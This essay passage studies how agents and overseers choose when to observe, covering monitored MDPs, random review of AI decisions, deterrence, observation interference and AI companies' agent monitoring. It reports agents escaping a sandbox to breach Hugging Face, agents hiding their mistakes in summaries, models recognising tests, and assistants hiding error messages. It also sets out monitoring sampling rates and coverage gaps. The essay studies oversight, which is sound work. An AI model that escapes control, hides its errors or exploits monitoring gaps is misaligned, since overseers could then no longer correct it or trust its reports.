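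$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r^{\mathrm e}_t + r^{\mathrm m}_t\big)\right],$$

which includes the rewards it does not see. A household robot that spills water while the owner is out has still done something bad, even if the floor dries before the owner returns. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the monitor has one state and every request succeeds at cost $c$.

Parisi and colleagues use a small example to show why the agent must not count an unseen reward as zero. The agent moves between three places, A, B and C. A round trip between B and C gives a reward of 1 one way and −1 the other, a total of 0. A round trip between A and B gives 2 one way and −10 the other, a total of −8. Monitoring is free in their version, but suppose the agent loses 0.2 for each move it monitors. If it counts unseen rewards as zero, it will monitor only the moves with positive rewards.

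| Round trip | Monitored move | True total | Total if unseen rewards count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | None | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | The move that earns 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| A and B | The move that earns 2 | −8.2 | 1.8 |

The agent chooses the worst of the three options. Because the agent pays to see its gains but avoids seeing its losses, its records show only successes.

A better method is to keep a *reward model*, a table of the average reward the agent has seen for each action in each environment state. The agent uses this average whenever the reward is hidden. Once it has seen the −10, it counts −10 for that move whether or not the monitor is on. It can monitor each of the four moves once, at a cost of 0.8, and then travel between B and C without using the monitor again.

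The monitor in this example reports the true rewards. If it instead clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, as is common in reinforcement learning, the two round trips would look equally good.

Parisi and colleagues compared five ways of handling unseen rewards on a nine-cell grid. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.2 for each step it is monitored. Two of the three versions of the task also have penalty cells that subtract 10. In the third version, the agent must press a button to turn the monitor on or off. The table shows whether each method learned the best policy. Each method's result was the same in all 100 runs.

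| Treatment of unseen rewards | Simple grid | With penalties | With penalties and a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | No | No | No |
| Skip the update | No | No | No |
| Learn environment and monitor values separately, maximise the sum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learn them separately, put the environment first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use a reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent that treated unseen rewards as zero crossed the penalty cells with the monitor off, then incurred the monitoring cost to see the reward at the goal. The agent that skipped updates when rewards were unseen learned only from monitored steps, so it incurred that cost all the way and, in the button version, moved at random when the monitor was off. Learning separate values for the environment and the monitor worked until one action affected both. On the button grid, the agent that maximised the sum of the two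 values got stuck against a wall in one corner, and the agent that put the environment first never turned the monitor off.

Parisi and colleagues prove that a learner with a reward model eventually finds the best policy if it keeps exploring, every reward is visible in at least one monitor state, and the monitor is truthful. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions and a fixed reward function. Hidden rewards still slow learning down. When rewards were noisy, an agent that saw every reward learned up to twice as fast.

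### Exploring when rewards are hidden

A reward model is useful only if the agent observes the rewards needed to train it. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large one far away. The agent sees a coin's value only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be valuable and walks to the nearer one. Normally a disappointing reward would correct its estimate and send it to the other coin. But the agent never presses the button because it expects the penalty, so it sees no reward and returns to the small coin forever.

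Their solution separates exploring from collecting reward. After $t$ steps, the agent finds the state and action it has tried least often, and counts those tries as $N$. If $\log t / N$ is above a threshold, it goes to that state and takes that action. Otherwise, it follows the policy it currently estimates to be best. A second set of value estimates, learned from a reward given only for reaching the chosen state and action, guides it there. The agent can always observe this reward, so it keeps exploring even if all its estimates of the real rewards are wrong. Exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time.

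Parisi and colleagues ran this method 100 times on each of several small tasks, with monitors that the agent had to ask, switch on or unlock by a sequence of actions. It was the only method that found the best policy in the great majority of runs on every task. Optimism was the best method when the environment was predictable and every reward was visible, but it settled on poor policies when a monitor simply hid half of the non-zero rewards at random.

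### Rewards that nobody will ever show

If a reward is never visible, no amount of exploration can guarantee the best policy. Suppose an agent can go up to collect some gold, or left to find either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. It should go left only if the treasure is there, but if it can never see what is on the left, its experience will be the same in either case.

An algorithm can guarantee the *minimax-optimal* policy, which is the best policy for the worst world consistent with everything the agent can see. In that world, each permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value, so the agent takes the gold and gives up the treasure, if there is one. When every reward is visible somewhere, only one world fits the evidence, so the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one.

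The difficulty is that the agent cannot tell at first whether a reward is permanently hidden or just hard to see. If it assumes the worst too soon, it will stop looking for rewards it could have found. *Beyond Optimism*'s method has the opposite fault, because it never corrects its initial guess about a reward it cannot see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, the agent pursues reward and assumes the worst about anything it has never seen. In the others, it ignores the task and tries to reveal unseen rewards, with less incentive after each failure. After $n$ failed attempts, the highest chance of success it still considers plausible is

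$$1 - e^{-\beta/n},$$

where $\beta$ sets how cautious the agent is about giving up. With $\beta = 3$, this is 26 per cent after 10 failures and 3 per cent after 100.

The resulting algorithm has the first guarantee for monitored MDPs that covers a finite amount of experience. The guarantee bounds the number of steps on which the algorithm does noticeably worse than the minimax-optimal policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this bound is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero probability of observing a reward, so it doubles if the monitor reveals rewards half as often.

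The algorithm beat the method from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 of 48 test problems and matched it on the other five. In a harder test, the monitor, when on, revealed rewards only 5 per cent of the time, and some cells had a permanently hidden reward of −10. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells, while the older one kept visiting them. The agent needed 30 per cent fewer steps on average when the experimenters told it in advance how the monitor worked.

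### Guessing rewards from similar situations

A table of rewards treats each state separately, so a single hidden reward can make learning fail because the agent cannot infer it from other states. A person would expect a plant in an unwatched room to need water like any other. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the table with a neural network that predicts rewards from what a simulated plant-watering robot can see. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for overwatering. Its world has more than $10^{18}$ states, far too many for a table.

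When the robot could ask for feedback at a penalty of 0.2, it soon learned to water the plants properly and stopped asking. In another test, it received feedback only in the left half of the room. No method can solve this problem if the two halves might follow different rules, but the robot watered the plants on the right almost as well as those on the left.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the right half only, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot could distinguish the cacti from the ordinary plants, but it watered both about equally often and never saw the penalties that would have corrected this behavior. It assumed that unmonitored things behave like the monitored things they resemble, which led it to guess correctly about the plants and wrongly about the cacti.

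To make the robot more careful, they trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks' predictions should be similar where the robot had plenty of feedback, but may differ where it had none. To train the cautious policy, they repeatedly drew ten of these networks and improved the policy's performance under the one that gave it the lowest reward, or its average performance under the lowest five.

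Both halves of a new room contained ordinary plants and cacti, and the right half also contained kinds of plant the robot had never had feedback on. With a single network, the robot watered one of these unfamiliar kinds about four times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants on the left, though the number varied widely between runs. The cautious policies watered the unfamiliar kind about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants 16 to 30 per cent more often than the single network did.

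These robots had feedback on cacti, so their training data included evidence that some plants should stay dry. If a robot has only seen plants that need water, 500 networks trained on its experience could all make the same mistake.

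## What can an overseer learn from occasional checks?

An overseer of a learned controller is a second observer with her own observation costs. Suppose a plant manager oversees the agent that runs the pump. Each check takes an hour of her time, which is worthwhile if the result could change what she does, such as whether she retrains the agent or switches it off. Unlike the agent, she also has reason to check because her checks can show how often the agent goes wrong and because the prospect of a check may change how it behaves.

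Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines, asked in 1970 how long a supervisor should wait between samples of a process. He assumed that the supervisor resets the controls after each sample, using the best information available. His method rests on *preposterior analysis*, which puts a value on a sample before anyone takes it:

1. List the results that the sample could give, and the probability of each.
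2. Find the best control setting for each result, and average the payoffs.
3. Subtract the payoff of the best setting without the sample.

The result is the bracketed term in the measuring value, calculated for a person instead of a program. The supervisor compares this term with the cost of a sample for different waiting times and picks the wait with the highest payoff.

Suppose the right setting wanders at random, so that the expected squared error of the old setting grows by $v$ each minute. The average squared error over a gap of $T$ minutes is then $vT/2$. If a sample costs $c$, the pump formula, with $v$ in place of $\lambda L$, gives the best gap as $T = \sqrt{2c/v}$. With $c = 1$ and $v = 0.02$, the supervisor should look every ten minutes.

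People do not follow such schedules closely. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which people sampled a smoothed random signal to predict it. Their score combined a cost for each sample with the squared error, as in this example. They departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways.

### Reading the controller's own log

The manager's easiest check is to read the agent's log. The agent inspects the pump every 32 minutes, so it catches about 16 per cent of five-minute faults. If the manager reads the whole log, she learns of those faults and no others. If she reads a random tenth of the entries, she learns of 1.6 per cent. She also adds her own delay to the agent's, because if the agent finds a failure after 16 minutes, she does not learn of it until she next opens the log.

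The log has the fewest observations where the agent's model is confidently wrong, because the agent checks least when it expects to find nothing. The manager can avoid relying on that model by visiting at random times, but random visits are slow to reveal brief faults. If the pump has a five-minute fault every 1,000 minutes, one random visit a day would find fewer than two faults a year on average, with a 16 per cent chance of finding none all year.

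### What a random sample reveals

Suppose a controller makes 1,000,000 decisions, 100 of them bad, and the overseer reviews a random 1 per cent. Each bad decision escapes review with probability 0.99, so the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

The chance of finding any particular bad decision is still only 1 per cent. The table shows how quickly the chance of finding at least one rises with the number of bad decisions, if the reviewer recognises every one she sees.

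| Bad decisions in a million | Chance of finding at least one | Number found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 10 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 100 |

An overseer who finds one bad decision in 10,000 reviews still knows little about how many there are in total. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the total could be from about 3 to 560. If the overseer finds 100, the range is 8,100 to 12,200, which is proportionally much narrower and accurate enough for most purposes.

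Reviews that find nothing wrong are harder to interpret. If the rate of bad decisions is $r$, the chance of 300 clean reviews is $(1-r)^{300}$, which is 5 per cent when $r$ is about 0.01. So 300 clean reviews are compatible with a rate of about 1 per cent, or 10,000 bad decisions in a million. More generally, $n$ clean reviews rule out only rates above roughly $3/n$, at 95 per cent confidence.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' sessions over five months, and that no real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for rare failures such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. For ten million sessions without a highest-severity alert, the $3/n$ rule puts the rate of the worst failures below about 3 in ten million, assuming the monitor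 would have detected every case. If it detected one in ten, the limit would be 3 in a million.

The limit also applies only to the kind of activity that the company monitored, so no number of clean coding sessions could rule out misbehaviour in other settings. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the incident began in internal evaluations where the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active.

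Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the bad decisions they see, the 63 per cent in the first example falls to 39 per cent. If they also wrongly flag one good decision in 1,000, they will raise about twenty false alarms for every bad decision they recognise.

Whether the overseer samples single decisions or whole days also matters. Suppose the million decisions fall evenly over 100 days, and she reviews one whole day, chosen at random, instead of scattered decisions. If there is one bad decision a day, she is certain to see one. If all 100 happened on the same day, she has a 1 per cent chance of seeing them all and a 99 per cent chance of seeing none. She sees one bad decision on average in both cases, but scattered reviews are much less likely to miss a cluster, just as scattered days of heart monitoring identified more patients than consecutive ones.

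Random review therefore suits failures that do limited harm each time and are either common or share a cause. When failures share a cause, one example can lead the overseer to it. Random review also helps compare models. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports on agents that wrote summaries of their work for later use and included instructions to hide mistakes. OpenAI found such instructions in 2.15 per cent of the monitored summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27 per cent of those from the training of a later model, GPT-6 Astra. A random 1,000 summaries from each would contain about 21 and 3 cases, enough to tell the two models apart.

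Occasional checks are a poor defence against a single disastrous act, which a 1 per cent sample misses 99 times out of 100. Even a large sample may contain no example of such an act to learn from. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that some consequential failures may be too rare to show up in routine use.

### When a rare check deters

The calculations so far assume that the controller behaves the same way however often the overseer checks. A controller that can expect a penalty might behave better. Suppose a bad decision gains it $g$, and the overseer reviews each decision with probability $p$. If she finds a bad one, she cancels the gain and imposes a penalty $F$. The controller then expects

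$$(1-p)g - pF$$

from a bad decision. This is negative, and the decision not worth making, only if

$$F > \frac{1-p}{p}\,g.$$

At a review rate of 1 per cent, the penalty must exceed 99 times the gain.

| Review rate | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.2% | 499 |
| 0.02% | 4,999 |

The condition does not include harm to other people. Deterring the agent from flooding the neighbour's land for a gain of 1 takes the same penalty as deterring it from a trivial shortcut with the same gain.

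The condition gets stricter when reviews are imperfect or slow. If the reviewer recognises half of the bad decisions, a 1 per cent review rate is effectively 0.5 per cent, and the multiple rises to 199. If she recognises all of them but the penalty arrives 50 steps later, a controller with a discount factor of 0.95 per step gives the penalty only 8 per cent of its full weight, and the multiple rises to about 1,300.

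The analysis so far assumes a controller that knows the review rate and uses it to calculate its expected reward. A learning agent has to discover the rate by being caught, which takes 100 bad decisions on average if the rate is 1 per cent. There is a 37 per cent chance that its first 100 bad decisions go unpunished, and by then it has had ample evidence that they increase its reward.

Yet, through the hot stove effect, a penalty may deter a learner even when it is too small to make bad decisions unrewarding on average. Suppose the agent values a bad decision at 1 and the alternative at 0, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. A penalty of 20 takes the estimate to −1.1. Bad decisions still earn 0.79 on average, but the agent will avoid them until exploration has led it to try eight more without a penalty. How well rare penalties work therefore depends on their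 size, how the agent learns and how much it explores.

### Learning from feedback on a sample

An overseer can also use her reviews to teach. Suppose a careful action earns 0.7, and a shortcut earns 1 but does harm worth 2 that only a reviewer can see. The shortcut's true value is therefore −1. The overseer reviews 1 per cent of decisions and reports the harm.

If the agent counts harm as zero whenever there is no review, the shortcut appears to earn $1 - 0.01 \times 2 = 0.98$, and the agent learns to take it. To correct this, the agent can learn only from reviewed decisions, where the shortcut always scores −1, or multiply any harm the reviewer reports by 100, which gives $1 - 0.01 \times 200 = -1$ on average. Both corrections work because a random 1 per cent of the decisions has the same average, in expectation, as all of them. The agent can also use the reward model from monitored MDPs,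 which predicts the harm of unreviewed decisions from the reviewed ones.

The multiplied harm of 200 is much larger than deterrence requires. The shortcut earns only 0.3 more than the careful action, and the agent keeps its reward of 1 here, so a penalty above 30 would make it choose the careful action. But a penalty of 200 gives the shortcut its true value, which the agent needs to compare the shortcut with other actions.

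Training on a sample is slower and less stable than training on everything. If scores vary by about 1, the agent needs on the order of 100 scored decisions to tell apart two actions whose average scores differ by 0.1. At a review rate of 1 per cent, that means 10,000 decisions. With the multiplied harm, the shortcut scores 1 on 99 occasions out of 100 and −199 on the other, so a short training run can easily give the wrong impression of its average score.

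The method also relies on the reviewer being right and choosing decisions at random. If she reviews mostly easy cases, the agent gets good feedback about those and little about the rest. The agent must also behave the same way whether or not a review follows. If it can tell which decisions will be reviewed, it may learn to be careful only on those, and the sample will no longer represent the other 99 per cent.

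Tests of language models raise a similar worry, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Surprisingly, OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is looking for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking the models even though they gave the wrong rate for each.

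### When the controller affects what the overseer sees

A controller can also influence what the overseer sees when she does look. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this for an AI assistant whose goal is exactly the human's. In an *assistance game*, the human and the assistant share one reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. In the partially observable version, each also sees only part of the world.

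An action *interferes with observations* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the second from the first by blurring or discarding parts of it.

In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that gains her 1 if the software is there and loses her 2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she does not run it and gets 0. If the assistant first turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on even though this reveals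 its failures.

Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI system's outputs and training favours the ones they prefer. Lang and colleagues had earlier shown that such training can reward a system for hiding error messages, because hiding them makes the result look better to the person judging it.

If the assistant knows nothing that the human does not also know, there is always a best joint plan in which it never interferes. Otherwise, even a perfectly helpful assistant may have reason to hide something:

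- **To pass on what it knows.** Suppose an engineer is choosing from a list of ten spare parts, and only the assistant knows that three of them fit. If it can do nothing except edit the list, removing the other seven tells her which ones fit, though she loses the details of the rest.
- **To learn what the human wants.** If one option is plainly the best today, her choice of it reveals nothing about her other preferences. Hiding some information can make her choice more revealing. The incentive disappears if she plays the game optimally or can simply tell the assistant what she prefers.
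- **To make a decision easier.** People choose wrongly more often when two options look close, and extra detail can make them look closer.

A small calculation shows how the last of these works. Suppose option A is better than option B by 1 in one situation and by 7 in another, and the two situations are equally likely. The *Boltzmann* model, a common model of human error, gives the probability of choosing the worse option as $1/(1+e^{\delta})$ when the apparent difference is $\delta$. Someone who can see the situation errs 27 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 and almost never when it is 7, for an average loss of 0.138. Someone who cannot see it acts on the average difference of 4, errs 1.8 per cent of the time, and loses 0.072 on average. That person is better off without the hidden information, because it could not change the right choice.

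The first incentive seems to contradict a basic result of decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by looking at the assistant's whole policy. Each edit of the parts list removes information, but the pattern of edits conveys more than the edits remove. They prove that there is a best joint plan in which the assistant never interferes, if interference is judged over the whole policy. In their experiments, an assistant with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere, even though interfering destroyed other useful information.

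An overseer who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, since she can allow for what it hides. But people usually check a learned controller because they do not know its policy. They cannot tell from a missing log entry alone whether the controller left it out to help them or to look better.

### Who decides when the overseer knows only part of the story?

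A related question is whether a system will let the overseer intervene. In the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. If the human is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant never has a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, examines the case where each side knows something the other does not.

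The paper's main example is a program that deletes files. The human knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code, and not running it gives 0.

| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
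| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for the human's decision, the human should allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code. The older code can lose at most 1, and asking would lead the human to block it on version 1.0, the only version where it works. If the assistant could tell the human which type of code it had, it could always wait, and the average would be 2.

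Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and need never defer to one who knows nothing it doesn't. Between these extremes, giving the human more information never lowers the best payoff, but it can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always defer when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it should defer on only one of its two types of code. The pair can then block the worst combination of code type and version and run the code in every other case, but only if the assistant runs the other type without asking.

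A system can therefore ask for approval less often without having become less cooperative, or more often without having become safer. The payoff may also leave out things the human cares about, so the plan that maximises it may not be the one she would want. Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, a shared payoff and free human feedback. When each check takes time or money, the overseer has a further reason to want fewer requests, which their model leaves out.

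### How much do AI developers monitor?

AI companies now face the overseer's problem with their own agents, which do much of the companies' internal work. Most of these companies use other AI models to review what the agents did, and people look at a small part of what those models flag.

OpenAI widened its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes several layers of monitoring. These layers cover every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. They also cover most work by models OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By 18 November, the monitoring covered every internal deployment in which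 a frontier model can use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Random sampling has a limited role in OpenAI's monitoring system. The first layer is a set of lightweight classifiers that read a model's internal activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* explains that a random 5 per cent of what they do not flag also goes to the next layer, an AI reviewer, to catch what they missed. If the classifiers missed 100 cases of the same problem, this sample would almost certainly include at least one, but it would probably not include a case that was the only one missed. Frontier training runs and Codex skip the classifiers, and the reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards gaps of at most 30 minutes between these checks.

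Shorter gaps between checks matter because some incidents unfold over hours. In a replay of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. In a real case in September, the monitors flagged a model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI had already studied the incident when it improved the monitors.

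An overseer can also review less than it intends to. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes how two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, tested the earlier OpenAI system. They found that about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic the company meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

Anthropic has relied more on sampling. The table shows the sampling rates for its internal traffic from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the company's own report. The last column is calculated from those rates and gives the chance that a random sample would include at least one of 100 bad actions.

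| Internal traffic | Share monitored | Chance of including at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and output from common agent software | All | 100% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | More than 99.9% |
| Reasoning and output with signs of tool use | 5% | 99% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 2% |

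Anthropic samples at the highest rates where agents can do the most, which is sensible if it has judged the risks correctly. But Diario TI notes that incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations fell within the traffic it sampled at 0.2 per cent. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and added a classifier to its riskier training environments.

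The proportion of bad actions that an overseer catches depends on more than the share of traffic monitored. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that developers report that share for each type of use, along with the share of simulated attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share that the reviewer escalates, and the delay before detection. Multiplying the three shares gives the proportion of bad actions that are escalated. Suppose a company monitors 25 per cent of some traffic, its monitors and filters pass 80 per cent of the bad actions they see to reviewers, and reviewers escalate 90 per cent of those. Reviewers would then escalate 18 per cent of all bad actions in that traffic. At Anthropic, about 50 records a week reach human reviewers, according to ai.rud.is.

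OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every case that employees had flagged independently. GovAI also points out that if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, this result is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtler misbehaviour. The manager has the same difficulty when she tests the pump agent's log against the faults her staff happened to notice.

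## How can the gaps be limited?

The simplest way to limit gaps is to forbid long ones. Suppose the pump's owner requires an inspection at least every 10 minutes, whatever the agent's model recommends. The average cost per minute is then

$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{2 \times 0.001 \times 10}{2} = 0.11,$$

compared with 0.063 for an inspection every 32 minutes. The longest time a failure can go unseen falls from 32 minutes to 10, and the most it can cost falls from 64 to 20. Over 1,000 minutes, the owner pays for about 69 more inspections and saves 22 in undetected failures, a net loss of 47.

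So the limit loses money if the agent's figures are right, but it protects against wrong ones. If a failure really costs more than about 6 per minute, inspecting every 10 minutes is cheaper than inspecting every 32. The engineer who overestimated the pump's reliability a hundredfold would have inspected every 316 minutes, at a true average cost of 0.289, and the limit would have kept that cost to 0.11. But the limit adds the most cost when the agent has good reason to inspect rarely. If the pump really is as reliable as the engineer thought, the limit raises the average cost from 0.006 to 0.1.

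A maximum gap between observations works best against long-lasting failures and damage that takes a known time to occur. Inspections every 10 minutes save every motor that would burn out after 10 minutes, and they catch half of all five-minute faults instead of 16 per cent. An engineer who compares each reading only with the previous one will still miss slow drift.

### Where to set the limit

Breeden and colleagues studied satellites that get their position from ground stations and calculated the longest gap for which they could guarantee safety. For a satellite approaching another in low orbit, with seven zones to avoid, the guarantee held for gaps of up to 390 seconds. For one that had to stay within 10 kilometres of an assigned point in a much higher orbit, it held for up to 8.18 hours.

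In a simulation, the second satellite stayed within its limits even with gaps of 11.4 hours. The guarantee is stricter because it assumes the largest possible thruster error throughout, which one safe simulation does not rule out. Shorter gaps take more of the ground station's time. In the low-orbit example, they also leave the satellite less time to fire its thrusters, because it cannot fire them during a measurement without corrupting the result.

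A designer can build a limit on gaps into the agent's choices. TaCoS, by Treven and colleagues, lets the designer set the longest time the agent may hold an action before it measures again. *When to look at a noisy Markov chain in sequential decision making* (2012) considers a monitor that either announces a change or chooses to look again in 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps, so no gap can exceed ten steps. An agent trained under such a limit can plan for the compulsory looks, but if the limit is added only after training, the agent may waste them.

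### Budgets and safety constraints

An agent that pays for each observation maximises its task reward minus $cN$, where $N$ is the number of observations. With a budget, it maximises the task reward alone, subject to a condition such as

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le B.$$

The designer no longer has to express an observation's cost in units of reward, only decide how many observations the system can afford.

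A limit on the average number of observations is still equivalent to a price. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* solves such a problem with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a charge per observation set so that the best policy uses exactly the budget. For the pump, a budget of one inspection every 10 minutes gives the same schedule as a price of 0.1. If an inspection really costs 1, this budget is equivalent to charging a tenth of the real cost.

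A fixed allowance works differently because the agent has to ration it. Suppose the agent may inspect the pump 45 times a day, or once every 32 minutes on average. If it uses 20 inspections in the first two hours, it has 25 left for the other 22 hours, and the average gap grows to about 53 minutes. The allowance limits the number of observations but not the length of the gaps, so an agent that uses all its inspections early can't check the pump again that day.

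A budget of free observations does, however, remove one reason for looking too rarely, since the agent saves nothing by leaving some unused. The agent that overestimated how often the hidden switch flips never looked when observations had a cost. With ten free looks, it would use them all and might discover its mistake if some came close together. An agent that believed it could predict the switch perfectly would still have no reason to look.

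*Solving Truly Massive Budgeted Monotonic POMDPs with Oracle-Guided Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains agents to inspect and maintain deteriorating components within a total budget. The agent tracks the average and variance of its belief about a component's condition. It incurs large penalties if it exceeds the budget or lets the component fail, and another penalty if its average belief is far from the true condition. This last penalty gives the agent a reason to learn the condition even when the knowledge would not change its next action. The designer must know the true condition to calculate this penalty, which is easier in a simulator than in a factory.

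A safety constraint limits the risk instead of the number of observations. For example, the owner could require that the chance of the pump being broken never exceeds 1 per cent. At a hazard rate of 0.001 per minute, this means inspecting about every 10 minutes, whatever an inspection or a failure costs. But the engineer who believes the hazard rate is 0.00001 would calculate that inspecting every 1,000 minutes satisfies the same constraint. A maximum gap set in minutes would not depend on her estimate of the hazard rate.

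Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, examine the common assumption that a controller will violate its safety limits only slightly if it samples fast enough. They adjust the control action so that the system meets a stricter condition at each sample, which keeps it within the original limits between samples. They also work out how often the controller must sample. They demonstrate the method in simulations of adaptive cruise control, where a stricter condition would typically mean staying farther behind the car ahead.

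### A cheap sensor that calls for an expensive one

The earlier comparison with event-triggered control assumed that a perfect sensor monitored the pump. Suppose instead that the pump has a pressure sensor that costs 0.005 per minute to run. It detects 90 per cent of failures immediately and misses the rest, because they leave the pressure unchanged. It also raises a false alarm every 500 minutes on average. The engineer inspects the pump after every alarm, at the usual cost of 1.

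False alarms then cost 0.002 per minute and true alarms 0.0009, so about three alarms in ten are real. The missed failures are rare, one every 10,000 minutes or about a week, but without routine inspections each would continue indefinitely. The best gap between routine inspections now depends only on the failures the sensor misses:

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1}{0.0001 \times 2}} = 100 \text{ minutes}.$$

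These inspections and the failures they find late cost 0.02 per minute, which brings the total to about 0.028.

| Arrangement | Cost per minute | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every 32 minutes | 0.063 | 16 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Inspect every 10 minutes | 0.110 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Sensor, and inspect every 100 minutes | 0.028 | 5 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Sensor, and inspect every 32 minutes | 0.042 | 1.6 minutes | 32 minutes |

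The cheapest arrangement, using the sensor and inspecting every 100 minutes, costs less than half as much as the original schedule and cuts the average delay by two thirds. But it triples the longest delay, and the failures that wait longest are the ones the sensor cannot detect. Keeping the 32-minute inspections alongside the sensor avoids this longer delay and still costs a third less than having no sensor. With inspections every 100 minutes, the sensor would remain worthwhile unless false alarms came more often than about every 27 minutes, provided the engineer still answered each one.

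An always-on sensor also catches short faults that occur between inspections, as long as they affect what it measures. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection* gives the example of seabirds that nest where there are no people. Battery-powered sensors can monitor such a site for months and turn on more power-hungry equipment when the birds arrive.

Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, study an intruder detector with a cheap motion sensor and a costly video camera. Only one runs at a time. The detector keeps a score that rises with evidence of an intruder and falls with evidence against one:

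1. It starts with the camera, and announces an intruder if the score passes a high threshold.
2. If the score falls below zero, it switches to the motion sensor.
3. It returns to the camera when the score climbs back to zero, or after $N$ motion readings at most.

The limit $N$ acts as a maximum gap between camera readings. Lubenia and Banerjee prove that it adds at most $N$ steps to the worst-case average delay. However strict the limit on false alarms, this delay stays within a constant of the delay with the camera always on. In simulations where each sensor ran half the time, their method detected changes sooner than random switching did. The proof assumes that either sensor can detect the change. If an intruder moves too slowly for the motion sensor, only the compulsory return to the camera can reveal the intruder.

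The single-sensor detector in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection* skips readings while a change seems unlikely. In simulations, it skipped up to 25 per cent of the readings before a change, with almost no extra delay in detecting it. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports that this approach does substantially better than deciding in advance which readings to skip.

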